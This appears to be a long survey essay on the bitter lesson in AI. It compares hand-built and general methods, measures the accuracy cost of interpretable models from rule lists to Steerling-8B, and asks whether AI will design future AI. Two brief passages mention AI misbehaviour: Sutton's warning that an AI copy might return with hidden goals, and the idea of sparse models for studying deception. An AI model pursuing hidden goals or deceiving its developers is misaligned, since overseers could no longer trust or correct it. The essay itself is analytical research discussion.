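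Lukas tested this on loans and on intensive care, using a score called AUROC. For loans, AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 0.5. All the models were trained on loans from 2011–2012. A transformer scored 0.720 on loans from that period and 0.681 on loans from 2015–2016. A simpler model, logistic regression with eight inputs chosen by experts, scored higher on the later loans than on the earlier ones, and beat the transformer on the later loans by at least 0.01. One of its inputs was the interest rate, which the lender had set using its own estimate of risk, so the simpler model relied partly on the output of another model.

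The intensive-care test predicted which patients would die in hospital. Here the larger model was a small neural network.

| Model | 2008–2014 (training) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, all numeric inputs | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression, nine expert-chosen inputs | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |

The neural network was more accurate in every period. Lukas still counts the test in favour of the simple model, because that model's score changed less. A stable score helps a hospital judge how far to trust a prediction, but it does not make the prediction more accurate. Overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, may also explain some of the network's decline. It would have lowered the network's score even on new patients from the same years.

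The same rule affects Lukas's comparison of 15 published domains, in which the expected kind of model won 13 times. Ten of the domains have shifting conditions, and Lukas counts eight of these as wins for the simpler model. But after the shift, the simpler model performed better in only six, tied in one and did worse in three. That is still a respectable record for simple models, though Lukas describes the comparison as exploratory, and it excludes domains where no one had published a comparison under shifting conditions.

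Simplicity is also different from built-in knowledge. In one of the six wins, a portfolio that puts the same amount into every stock beat one that uses estimates of returns and risks. The equal split contains no knowledge of the companies, and it wins because those estimates are too noisy to help.

Drug dosing is a better example of knowledge that survives a change in conditions. A pharmacokinetic model treats the body as a few connected compartments, and in the simplest version the amount of drug $A$ falls at a rate proportional to what is left:

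$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-rA$$

Once $r$ is estimated from a patient's blood tests, the equation also applies to a dosing schedule the patient has never been given. A network trained on hospital records might learn when nurses usually draw blood, and make errors when the schedule changes. Lukas gives this as an illustration and doesn't measure the difference.

Lukas also argues that drifting domains can never supply enough data, because old records go out of date. The paper's figures don't support this for intensive care. If records remain useful for about three years and a hospital adds 7,000 stays a year, it has 21,000 usable stays, while Lukas's rule of thumb requires 1,200 for a twelve-variable problem. Lukas answers that drift increases the number of variables a model must account for, but doesn't say by how much.

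### Driverless cars

Driverless cars face both slow feedback and changing conditions, and their developers disagree about how much knowledge to build in. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, equips its cars with detailed maps made in advance, and with laser and radar sensors as well as cameras. Its engineers have traditionally divided driving into stages, such as detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. Tesla moved towards end-to-end learning in 2024, when it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code with a network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Waymo's cars also rely heavily on learned networks, so the two companies' approaches differ only in degree.

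Waymo's approach works on a large scale. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, using state regulators' data, that the company completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21.

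An outside study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

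There are several reasons for this:

- Companies have to report any contact that causes damage or injury, whereas most data on human drivers comes from police reports. US regulators estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects its injury comparison for this, but has no such estimate for crashes that set off airbags.
- Location matters a great deal. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that drove only in Phoenix, no better than people there, would look more than three times as safe as San Francisco's drivers.
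- Federal reporting rules changed in June 2025, as Waymo (2025) notes in the release notes for its data, so figures from before and after that date may not match.
- Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. This probably explains little of the gap, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent.
- The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a case where a wheel came off.

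These figures compare Waymo with human drivers, so we can't infer from them how an end-to-end system would have done. Tesla's supervised system has a person ready to take over, so its crash figures measure the driver and the software together. Even if both companies logged driverless miles on the same streets, their cars would still have different sensors, which could matter more than the difference in built-in knowledge. The evidence shows that a system with a lot of built-in structure can drive more safely than the average person, but not that the structure is necessary.

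Safety testing also suffers from slow feedback. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is less than half that, a new version of the software would have to drive about 29 million miles without a serious crash. Developers can't test every change this way, so they rely on simulation, recorded drives and less serious incidents. Maps and explicit stages give engineers something to check in the meantime, but someone has to map each new city and keep the map up to date.

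### Narrow systems that learn

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* distinguishes specialising a system, which means concentrating training and capacity on one task, from building in knowledge of that task. Successful specialised systems are therefore not necessarily evidence against the bitter lesson, although people sometimes cite them as such.

CUDA Agent, which Dai and colleagues trained on graphics-chip programs, is specialised in this sense. On the hardest level, it beat the compiler on 90% of tasks, compared with about 50% for two leading general models of late 2025. Its advantage came mostly from practice. AlphaGo Zero was narrower still and had even less built-in knowledge. By contrast, the Cyc project combines a very broad purpose with a great deal of built-in knowledge, in the form of millions of common-sense statements written by hand since 1984.

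The main argument for specialists is that compute and capacity are limited. A system can put all of them into one task or divide them among many, and training on one task can make a network worse at another. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. This is weaker support, because real problems are a small, related subset of the possible ones. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can improve all of them when they share structure, and that general language models have already displaced the specialists in mathematics contests.

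### The conditions behind the pattern

In the cases where general methods clearly overtook built-in knowledge, four conditions usually held:

1. A program could score each attempt, or people had already labelled a large number of examples.
2. Attempts or examples were cheap enough to collect in the hundreds of thousands, and usually in the millions.
3. The system faced much the same conditions in use as in training.
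4. People didn't already have an exact and cheap method, or know an exact symmetry too large to learn from examples.

Pocket calculators and lattice physics don't meet the fourth condition, most laboratory chemistry doesn't meet the second, and parts of medicine and finance don't meet the third. When a condition isn't met, general methods may do worse than methods with built-in knowledge, but only if that knowledge is correct and suited to the task.

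A task can also move from one side to the other. The second condition seems the easiest to change, because money can buy more parallel checks or a larger archive. Dai and colleagues trained their model on graphics-chip programming about three months before Rozanov and colleagues described the same task as one where feedback is too slow for purely data-driven methods. Money helps less with drift, because nobody can collect data from conditions that don't exist yet.

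## The measured price of models built to be understood

Researchers directly measure the performance lost to legibility by building a model that people can understand and comparing it with the best opaque model on the same task. The result depends on what they mean by understanding. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by whether a person can do the whole calculation by hand (simulatable), say what each part contributes (decomposable), or only follow the procedure that produces the answer (algorithmically transparent). Another test, which matters more for neural networks, is whether people can predict when a model will fail.

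### Three rules against 130 factors

It is a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors into account to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin's alternative fits in four lines:

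- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. Anyone can work through the rule list by hand, and a judge can see at once that it ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that it does.

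The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from data. CORELS looks for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified by } f+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

The user sets $\lambda$, a penalty on complexity, in advance. If $\lambda=0.01$, the list gets another rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

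COMPAS is a weak baseline, though. Experts designed it without a learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a large learned model could have achieved. Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable and standard learning methods predicted many kinds of re-arrest about equally well, which is better evidence, at least for this task.

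Rudin makes the general claim mainly for tables with columns that are already meaningful, such as age or number of prior offences. Ganguly and Menzies (2025), in *How Low Can You Go?*, give one reason why simple methods can do well on such data. They divided a table of 10,000 rows into 4,096 possible combinations of values and found only about 100 in use, which leaves little for a complicated model to learn. On 127 optimisation tasks, mostly from software engineering, simple methods with a few dozen labelled examples got over 90% of the way to the best known result. But one of these methods was random sampling, so a simple method does not necessarily give anyone much understanding.

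A fixed benchmark may also overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a model people can understand. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models revealed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. Long lists of inputs also introduce errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

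### Additive models and their rivals

A rule list is too crude for many tables. An additive model is more flexible and calculates a score from $p$ columns as

$$\text{score}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

Each $f$ is a curve the model learns for one column. In a model of loan defaults, a person could plot the curve for debt, see where the risk starts to rise, and read off how much an applicant's debt added to the score. This makes the model decomposable, although few people could simulate dozens of curves in their heads.

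The leading additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds a curve for each column from many small decision trees, each of which uses only that column and corrects some of the remaining error. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost and CatBoost also add up trees that correct earlier errors, but each tree can combine many columns, and nobody can follow hundreds of such trees together. An additive model, like a chess evaluation that adds up separate scores, misses interactions, such as two drugs that are dangerous only together, unless someone adds a term for the pair.

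Both kinds of model now compete with pretrained table models, which are networks trained on large numbers of artificial tables. Given a real table with known answers, such a network predicts the answers for new rows without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared all three kinds in 386 evaluations from four collections of classification tasks. The averages below give every evaluation equal weight.

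| Model | Average accuracy | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (pretrained table model) | 84.5% | Nothing directly |
| TICL³ (guided by TabICLv2) | 83.4% | A separate linear rule for each prediction |
| CatBoost (tree ensemble) | 82.1% | Single trees, but not their sum |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 81.5% | Single trees, but not their sum |
| EBM (additive model) | 81.0% | A curve for each column |
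| Logistic regression | 76.0% | A weight for each column |

The EBM was 1.1 points less accurate than CatBoost and 3.5 points less accurate than the pretrained model. Most of the gap with CatBoost came from one of the four collections. Eisenberg and colleagues limited training to 1,600 rows per table, so the gaps could differ on larger tables.

Other comparisons of additive models with tree ensembles reach different results. On the 24 real data sets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM's AUROC was within 0.002 of the best tree ensemble's. Two more compact interpretable models trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014 over all 40 data sets, so in this test shortening the explanation lowered AUROC more than making the model additive did. For predicting quantities rather than categories, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive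 Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranks an EBM ahead of XGBoost but behind a pretrained model. But on Eisenberg and colleagues' 119 tasks of this kind, the EBM's error was 12% higher than CatBoost's.

Different tables and settings probably explain part of the disagreement. The EBM that outranked XGBoost had four interaction terms, which its developers chose with the help of a pretrained table model, whereas *FlagGAM* (2026) tests the EBM without interactions. Using an opaque model to find interactions is an easy way to improve a readable model, and Rudin also accepts opaque models as research tools.

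The pretrained models have a clearer lead. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1,866 for the model of that name over 51 data sets, compared with 1,394 for a tuned combination of CatBoost models. That gap implies that TabPFN-3.5 would win about 94% of their comparisons. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a measure that, unlike Elo, reflects how much the models' errors differ. It is the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the best method on each data set. The average is 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.1% for CatBoost, so CatBoost's error is roughly a tenth higher. Linear models, which are easier to understand than either, were already 570 Elo points behind CatBoost in *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the benchmark.

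Rudin's claim therefore held up fairly well against the opaque models of 2018, but less well against those of 2026. Pretrained table models are a general method, and their success fits Sutton's pattern, though people still design the artificial tables used to train them. *TabAbax* (2026) gained 336 Elo over an earlier model in predicting quantities, and 228 of those points came from changing the artificial tables alone. This design work improves the predictions but doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

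### A readable last step

TICL³, the interpretable model that came closest to TabICLv2 in the table, uses TabICLv2 as its pretrained model. It first fits one linear rule to the pretrained model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new row, it then finds up to 400 training rows that the pretrained model represents similarly, and fits a linear correction to the errors the first rule makes on them. The rule and the correction add up to a single linear rule for that row, so each column's contribution to the score is exact.

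The explanation doesn't cover how the pretrained model chose those similar rows. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a column with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which rows TICL³ uses. A person could learn the shared rule once and apply it everywhere, but on ten data sets it was only 76.1% accurate on its own, compared with 89.9% with the local corrections.

An exact explanation of a model's score can also miss which columns in the data determined the correct answer. Eisenberg and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they knew those columns. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen columns, TICL³ scored 0.54. LIME, which explains an opaque model from the outside, averaged 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2, although its explanations play no part in the predictions.

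On one of the collections, a fast version of TICL³ took twice as long to predict as a single copy of TabICLv2 and 12 times as long to set up, and it was still one point less accurate. Extra compute can't close such a gap if the model can't represent an interaction. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 data sets and found that methods that search for the simplest possible model took much longer to train.

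### Transformers with most connections removed

Language doesn't come in ready-made columns, so a model can't assign a curve to each one. An ordinary transformer also spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts, which makes it hard to isolate the part that does a given job. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections during training.

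After each training step, their program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest part of the network that could perform it with every other unit frozen at its average value. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

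One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. A unit in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the place where the text has to close.

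In another task, the model must close a list with either one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average, and the full model did fail this way. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused errors. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on the long lists too. Understanding this circuit meant that people could name its parts, follow its calculation and predict failures they had not yet seen.

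The team studied only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. For the other tasks, the team measured circuit size, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge doesn't fully capture understanding. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the weights that remain in a sparse model, far more than in ordinary models.

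Gao and colleagues estimate that a model built to be understood takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as an ordinary model of similar ability. If the price of compute halves every two years, it would take 13 to 20 years to fall by that factor. If budgets grow fivefold a year, a developer who built such models would be about three to four years behind competitors.

Weight-sparse models run inefficiently partly because their scattered zeros break up the solid blocks of numbers that graphics chips multiply quickly. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits built for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. A chip designed for sparse models would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never be as efficient as an ordinary chip, because it would need extra wiring to route every weight separately. They think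 weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study ordinary ones rather than replace them. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translators between the layers of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A developer could then keep the efficient model and train a sparse one only to study a narrow behaviour, such as deception.

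### A language model with named concepts

A much cheaper approach makes only the last stage of a language model readable. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, used it for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a "concept module" that sits between the main network and the output. It splits the network's final internal state into three parts, so that the score for a possible next word $y$ is

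$$\text{score}(y)=\hat{k}\cdot W_y+\hat{u}\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here $W_y$ is the list of numbers that the output stage uses for the word $y$. The part $\hat{k}$ comes from about 33,000 named concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. The part $\hat{u}$ comes from about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the three parts are added together, people can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

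On average, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the score by size, so the share that people can name is smaller. The team could have raised the figure to 100% by dropping the remainder, but they kept the remainder because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

A named concept may also not mean what its label says. A commenter in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The objection is partly wrong, because the concept contributions are part of the calculation that produces each word. But those contributions don't explain why the main network activated a concept. Another language model rated how well each concept's most strongly linked words matched its label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Here "understood" means people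 can name some of the direct contributions to an output, which is much less than following a whole circuit.

All the measurements of the module's overhead come from Guide Labs. The module contains about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights and adds roughly the same percentage to the compute needed per word. To test whether it also makes the model learn less well, the team trained ordinary and diffusion language models (which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right) with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed offset. Guide Labs calls it a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*.

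A small increase in error can take a lot of compute, and therefore money, to remove. In the team's diffusion models without the module, error was proportional to $C^{-0.053}$, where $C$ is compute. At that rate, offsetting a 1% increase in error takes about 21% more compute, and offsetting a 5% increase takes about 2.5 times as much compute.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the work, also compares Steerling-8B with six opaque models whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven tests, while the six opaque models average 57.8%. It scores higher overall than LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of the two mathematics tests. On the other five, those two models each average more than two points higher. Guide Labs had added extra mathematics and code late in training, so the comparison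 reflects the choice of data as well as the concept module.

### Does the price grow with scale?

None of these models needed people to write down how to do the task. CORELS found its rules, the EBM learned its curves, and the sparse transformer learned to match quotation marks. They are further counterexamples to the assumption that understood components need built-in task knowledge. Steerling-8B comes closest to fitting the assumption, because its developers supplied concept labels for its training text, but an automated system produced the labels and the model learned how to use them. People did restrict the form of each model, limiting CORELS to a few rules, the EBM to separate curves, the sparse transformer to few connections, and Steerling-8B to a sum of concepts. Such a restriction is an inductive bias, and it can hurt performance even if it contains no knowledge of the task.

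A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that the restriction will hurt performance more as models grow, because harder tasks need more complicated solutions. There is some evidence for this from tabular data. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data and that a person can work through. Billa and colleagues found that it did very well on small tables, but its performance fell relative to other interpretable methods on larger ones. Its formulas stayed short even when the data could support longer ones. Billa and colleagues suspect that the rule for choosing among formulas penalised length too heavily, and a looser rule would give more accurate formulas that are harder to read.

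When Gao and colleagues made a sparse transformer wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret. But they have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large even if the method works, and think some behaviour may have no simple description. Sutton made a similar point when he called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex".

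Steerling-8B is the main evidence against a growing penalty for interpretability, but a constant gap in error can require a growing multiple of compute. Suppose an opaque model follows the earlier illustrative learning curve, $0.5+4C^{-0.2}$, and an interpretable model's error is always 0.1 higher at the same compute. To match an opaque model trained with 32 units of compute, the interpretable model needs about 1.3 times as much. At 32,768 units, it needs about three times as much. It cannot match an opaque model whose error is 0.6 or lower with any amount of compute, because its own error always stays above 0.6.

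Guide Labs' measurements don't show whether this will happen. In the fitted curves, error falls faster with the module than without it, which would mean the gap is closing. But the module makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge probably makes the curve too steep. The fits also give the diffusion models a lower error floor with the module (1.94) than without it (2.66). Restricting a model's last stage is unlikely to make the text itself more predictable, and the uncertainty ranges of the two floors overlap. Training an opaque version of Steerling-8B on the same data would at least show how large the gap is at 8 billion weights.

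## Whether the pattern forecasts AI designed by AI

In the comparisons of readable and opaque models, people chose the form of every model and designed the training procedure that filled in its content. If AI systems take over those choices, developers who want understood components may no longer decide what a component looks like. Some researchers think the bitter lesson predicts this shift.

### Clune's extrapolation

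Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, published an early version of this prediction in *AI-GAs* (2019), two months after Sutton's essay. The paper describes a sequence that recurs in machine learning. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they design some components and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. Once they have enough data and compute, they let the algorithm learn the entire system, and the result often performs better. Computer vision, Clune's clearest example, went from hand-coded programs to hand-designed SIFT features with a trained classifier, and then to fully learned networks.

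Clune expects the same sequence in "the machinery of machine learning itself", meaning network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would produce all three. In what he calls the manual approach, people have to invent every building block of intelligence and then combine them. He lists nearly 60 candidates, from convolution to theory of mind, and notes that a block may work well with some of the others and badly with the rest. He also argues that evolution, an automatic process, has already succeeded by producing the human mind, though it needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". He thinks the automatic route is more likely to reach general AI first, but says he is very uncertain.

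This extrapolation contains three forecasts:

1. AI systems will do the designing that people do now.
2. Their designs will outperform people's designs.
3. People will understand those designs less well than they understand their own.

Any of these could come true without the others. A company might let AI systems design components because they cost less than engineers, even if the designs are no better. A better design might also be simpler and easier to explain. Clune made the forecast about understanding when he wrote that an AI-GA would probably produce "a complex machine whose inner workings we do not understand". He gives this as one reason to keep building AI by hand as well, since people learn how something works by building it.

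Sutton also expects AI systems to design other AI systems, but he is more optimistic that people will understand them. He told Patel in 2025 that people can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but that we do understand an intelligence we design. Since his essay calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex, he presumably means that people will understand how such a system learns, but not everything it has learned.

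### People designed the methods that won

The historical record supports Clune's forecasts less than it seems to. People designed backpropagation, Monte Carlo tree search, convolution and the transformer. In Sutton's cases, systems with built-in knowledge of chess, speech or vision lost to systems with better meta-methods, which people had also designed. Meta-methods that lost usually lost to others that people had invented, as the LSTM did to the transformer. Clune's best evidence about meta-methods was that automatic architecture search held the ImageNet record at the time, but the human-designed transformer soon became the more influential architecture.

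Sutton's explanation for the pattern may also apply less well to meta-methods. He thinks built-in knowledge fails because the world is too complicated for people to write down. A meta-method such as gradient descent can be very short, so human designers are at less of a disadvantage. But the number of ways to combine even a few dozen short components is enormous, and a computer can try far more of them than a person can.

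Each test of a new learning algorithm requires an entire training run, which takes a lot of compute and makes feedback slow. Developers can test designs on small models, but a design with a worse scaling exponent may perform better on a small model and worse on a large one. An automatic search that relies on small-model tests will then choose the wrong design.

Someone also has to supply the search procedure. Clune acknowledges that researchers may have to provide some elements of an AI-GA, such as the basic kinds of unit it builds networks from. A more modest version of his forecast is therefore that people will design fewer, higher-level components and leave the rest to a search.

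### What if researchers multiply with compute?

Patel suggested to Sutton that the lesson might stop applying once AI systems can do research. In Patel's view, hand-crafted solutions lose because compute grows exponentially and the supply of human researchers doesn't. Automated researchers are programs, so their number can grow as fast as the compute that runs them. With millions of them, it might make sense to go back to "good old-fashioned AI" and have them hand-craft a solution to every problem.

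*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, estimates that compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. If that rate held for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today, more than the number of people alive. The report stresses that these estimates are uncertain and that the trends may not last.

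Patel's argument addresses only one way built-in knowledge can do harm, which is by taking up researchers' time. A component that caps performance or doesn't scale with the rest of the program does so no matter who wrote it. AI researchers also use compute that the developer could have used for training.

Sutton first questioned the premise, saying that if general methods have already produced AI at the level of human researchers, "then we're done". He added that if these AI researchers are not superhuman, neither is any knowledge they put into other systems. Patel answered that AlphaGo was already superhuman and AlphaZero still beat it, so there is room for improvement above the human level. Sutton replied that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo because it learned from experience instead of human knowledge, so he saw no reason to bring in other agents' expertise.

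The Go results partly support both of them. Human researchers produced most of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero, as Patel would expect, but they did so by improving the general method rather than hand-crafting knowledge of Go. A large population of AIs doing research might do the same and never return to old-fashioned AI.

When Patel pressed him, Sutton called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history". He said it covers 70 years and need not apply to the next 70. Anyone who cites the essay as a forecast is relying on a pattern that Sutton does not regard as a law.

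Sutton was more interested in whether an AI system that gets more compute should use it to become more capable or to run a copy that learns about something else and reports back. He doesn't know which is better, but he warned that you could "lose your mind this way", because the copy might bring back viruses or hidden goals. If he is right, AI systems that design other AI systems will have their own reason to want components they can inspect, though those components might be understandable only to AI systems.

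### Brooks and the history of steam

In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (November 2026), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for his sceptical predictions about technology, objects to extrapolating from any run of successes. He uses steam power as his example. From 1712 steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later a more efficient engine made steam useful in factories, and then in boats and trains. By 1838 a steamship could carry enough coal to cross an ocean and still make a profit on its cargo, and the turbine of 1884 allowed steam to generate electricity. But steam lost out to other ways of powering cars, and it was never suited to aeroplanes or rockets.

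Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning, after about 80 years of development, may likewise stop solving new problems. They might give way to different learning methods or to something other than machine learning. He doesn't say when, and his example shows that the timing is hard to predict. Someone who forecast the end of steam in 1750 would have been wrong for 150 years. Steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity, so a technology can remain essential long after it stops solving new problems.

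Brooks's argument is a good reason to doubt that scaling today's methods will be enough. It provides little support for hand-designed components, because the engines that replaced steam were new inventions, not a return to horses. It doesn't count against Clune either, since AI systems might invent whatever comes next. Brooks adds that new technologies take decades of sustained work to become practical, so people should be developing the successors now. If AI systems can do much of that work, it might take considerably less time.

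### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Recent results test Clune's forecasts more directly. In reinforcement learning, machines have found learning rules that compete with the best human designs. Many of the human rules use a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the total future reward from a situation $s$. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent, corrects the prediction after each step:

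$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the system has just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If things turn out better than predicted, the bracket is positive and the prediction rises. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping.

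*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) automated the choice of both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. The resulting rule included an alternative to value functions and its own form of bootstrapping. The rule came from toy environments but also worked on Atari video games, though it performed well below the best human-designed rules.

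Its successor, DiscoRL, which a Google DeepMind team published in *Nature* in 2025, closed that gap. It works as follows:

1. Many agents play many different games. Each agent's network outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, along with several lists of numbers that have no assigned meaning.
2. A second network, which is the learning rule, reads a stretch of an agent's experience and outputs a target for the policy and for the lists. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.
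3. The program measures how much reward the agents earn after learning in this way, and changes the rule's weights to increase it.

Disco57, the version that learned from 57 Atari games, beat all existing rules on those games, including the one used by MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. This test favours Disco57 somewhat because it learned from the same games, but it also did well on games it had not learned from. Disco103, which learned from 103 environments, generalised better still. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes it as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on three sets of games.

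*GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up, reports that Disco57 reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. The longest-lived agents played for 200 million steps, so the search used the equivalent of three full training runs per game, probably fewer than a human researcher would need to invent and tune a new rule. The search still used a lot of compute by academic standards. *GREMLIN* had a budget of 225 million steps, about 150 times less than Disco57's total.

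These results support the forecast that machine-made designs will beat human ones, at least for learning to play video games. They also extend Sutton's pattern to the design of learning rules, because the discovered rule improved when the search included more varied and more complex environments. But people designed the search. They decided that a rule should output targets, used gradient descent to improve it, and trained an ordinary value function to estimate whether a change to the rule helped. *GREMLIN*'s learned rules still rely on Adam, a human-designed optimiser published in 2014, to turn gradients into weight changes.

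Built-in structure can help at this level too. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work showing that learning rules with built-in symmetries generalise better to new tasks.

A reader can understand temporal-difference learning from its formula, but the DiscoRL rule is a neural network, and nobody can say exactly how it will treat an unfamiliar situation. The team did find that the rule uses bootstrapping and that its unlabelled predictions change sharply before important events, such as a large reward. These findings fall far short of a full explanation, so in this case the forecast that people will understand machine-made designs less well has come true.

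In 2022, however, Lu and colleagues searched within a restricted family of rules that had theoretical guarantees. They identified the main features of the small network that won and wrote a short formula with the same features. The formula performed about as well as the network. People can therefore use a learned rule to derive one they understand, provided the restriction keeps the learned rule simple enough to analyse.

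### Optimisers that people and machines designed

The competition between human and machine designs has gone differently for optimisers, which use the gradient of the error to calculate how far to move each weight.

Google's VeLO, from 2022, is a neural network that works as an optimiser. Its developers spent about 4,000 chip-months training it on a wide range of small tasks, and on such tasks it usually did better, without any tuning, than human-designed optimisers. It generalised poorly to models with more than about 500 million weights and to very long training runs. An independent test in 2023 found that it was not reliably better than well-tuned competitors on standard benchmarks. VeLO therefore had little practical advantage, and it was harder to understand than a human-designed optimiser because no one can read the network that produces its output.

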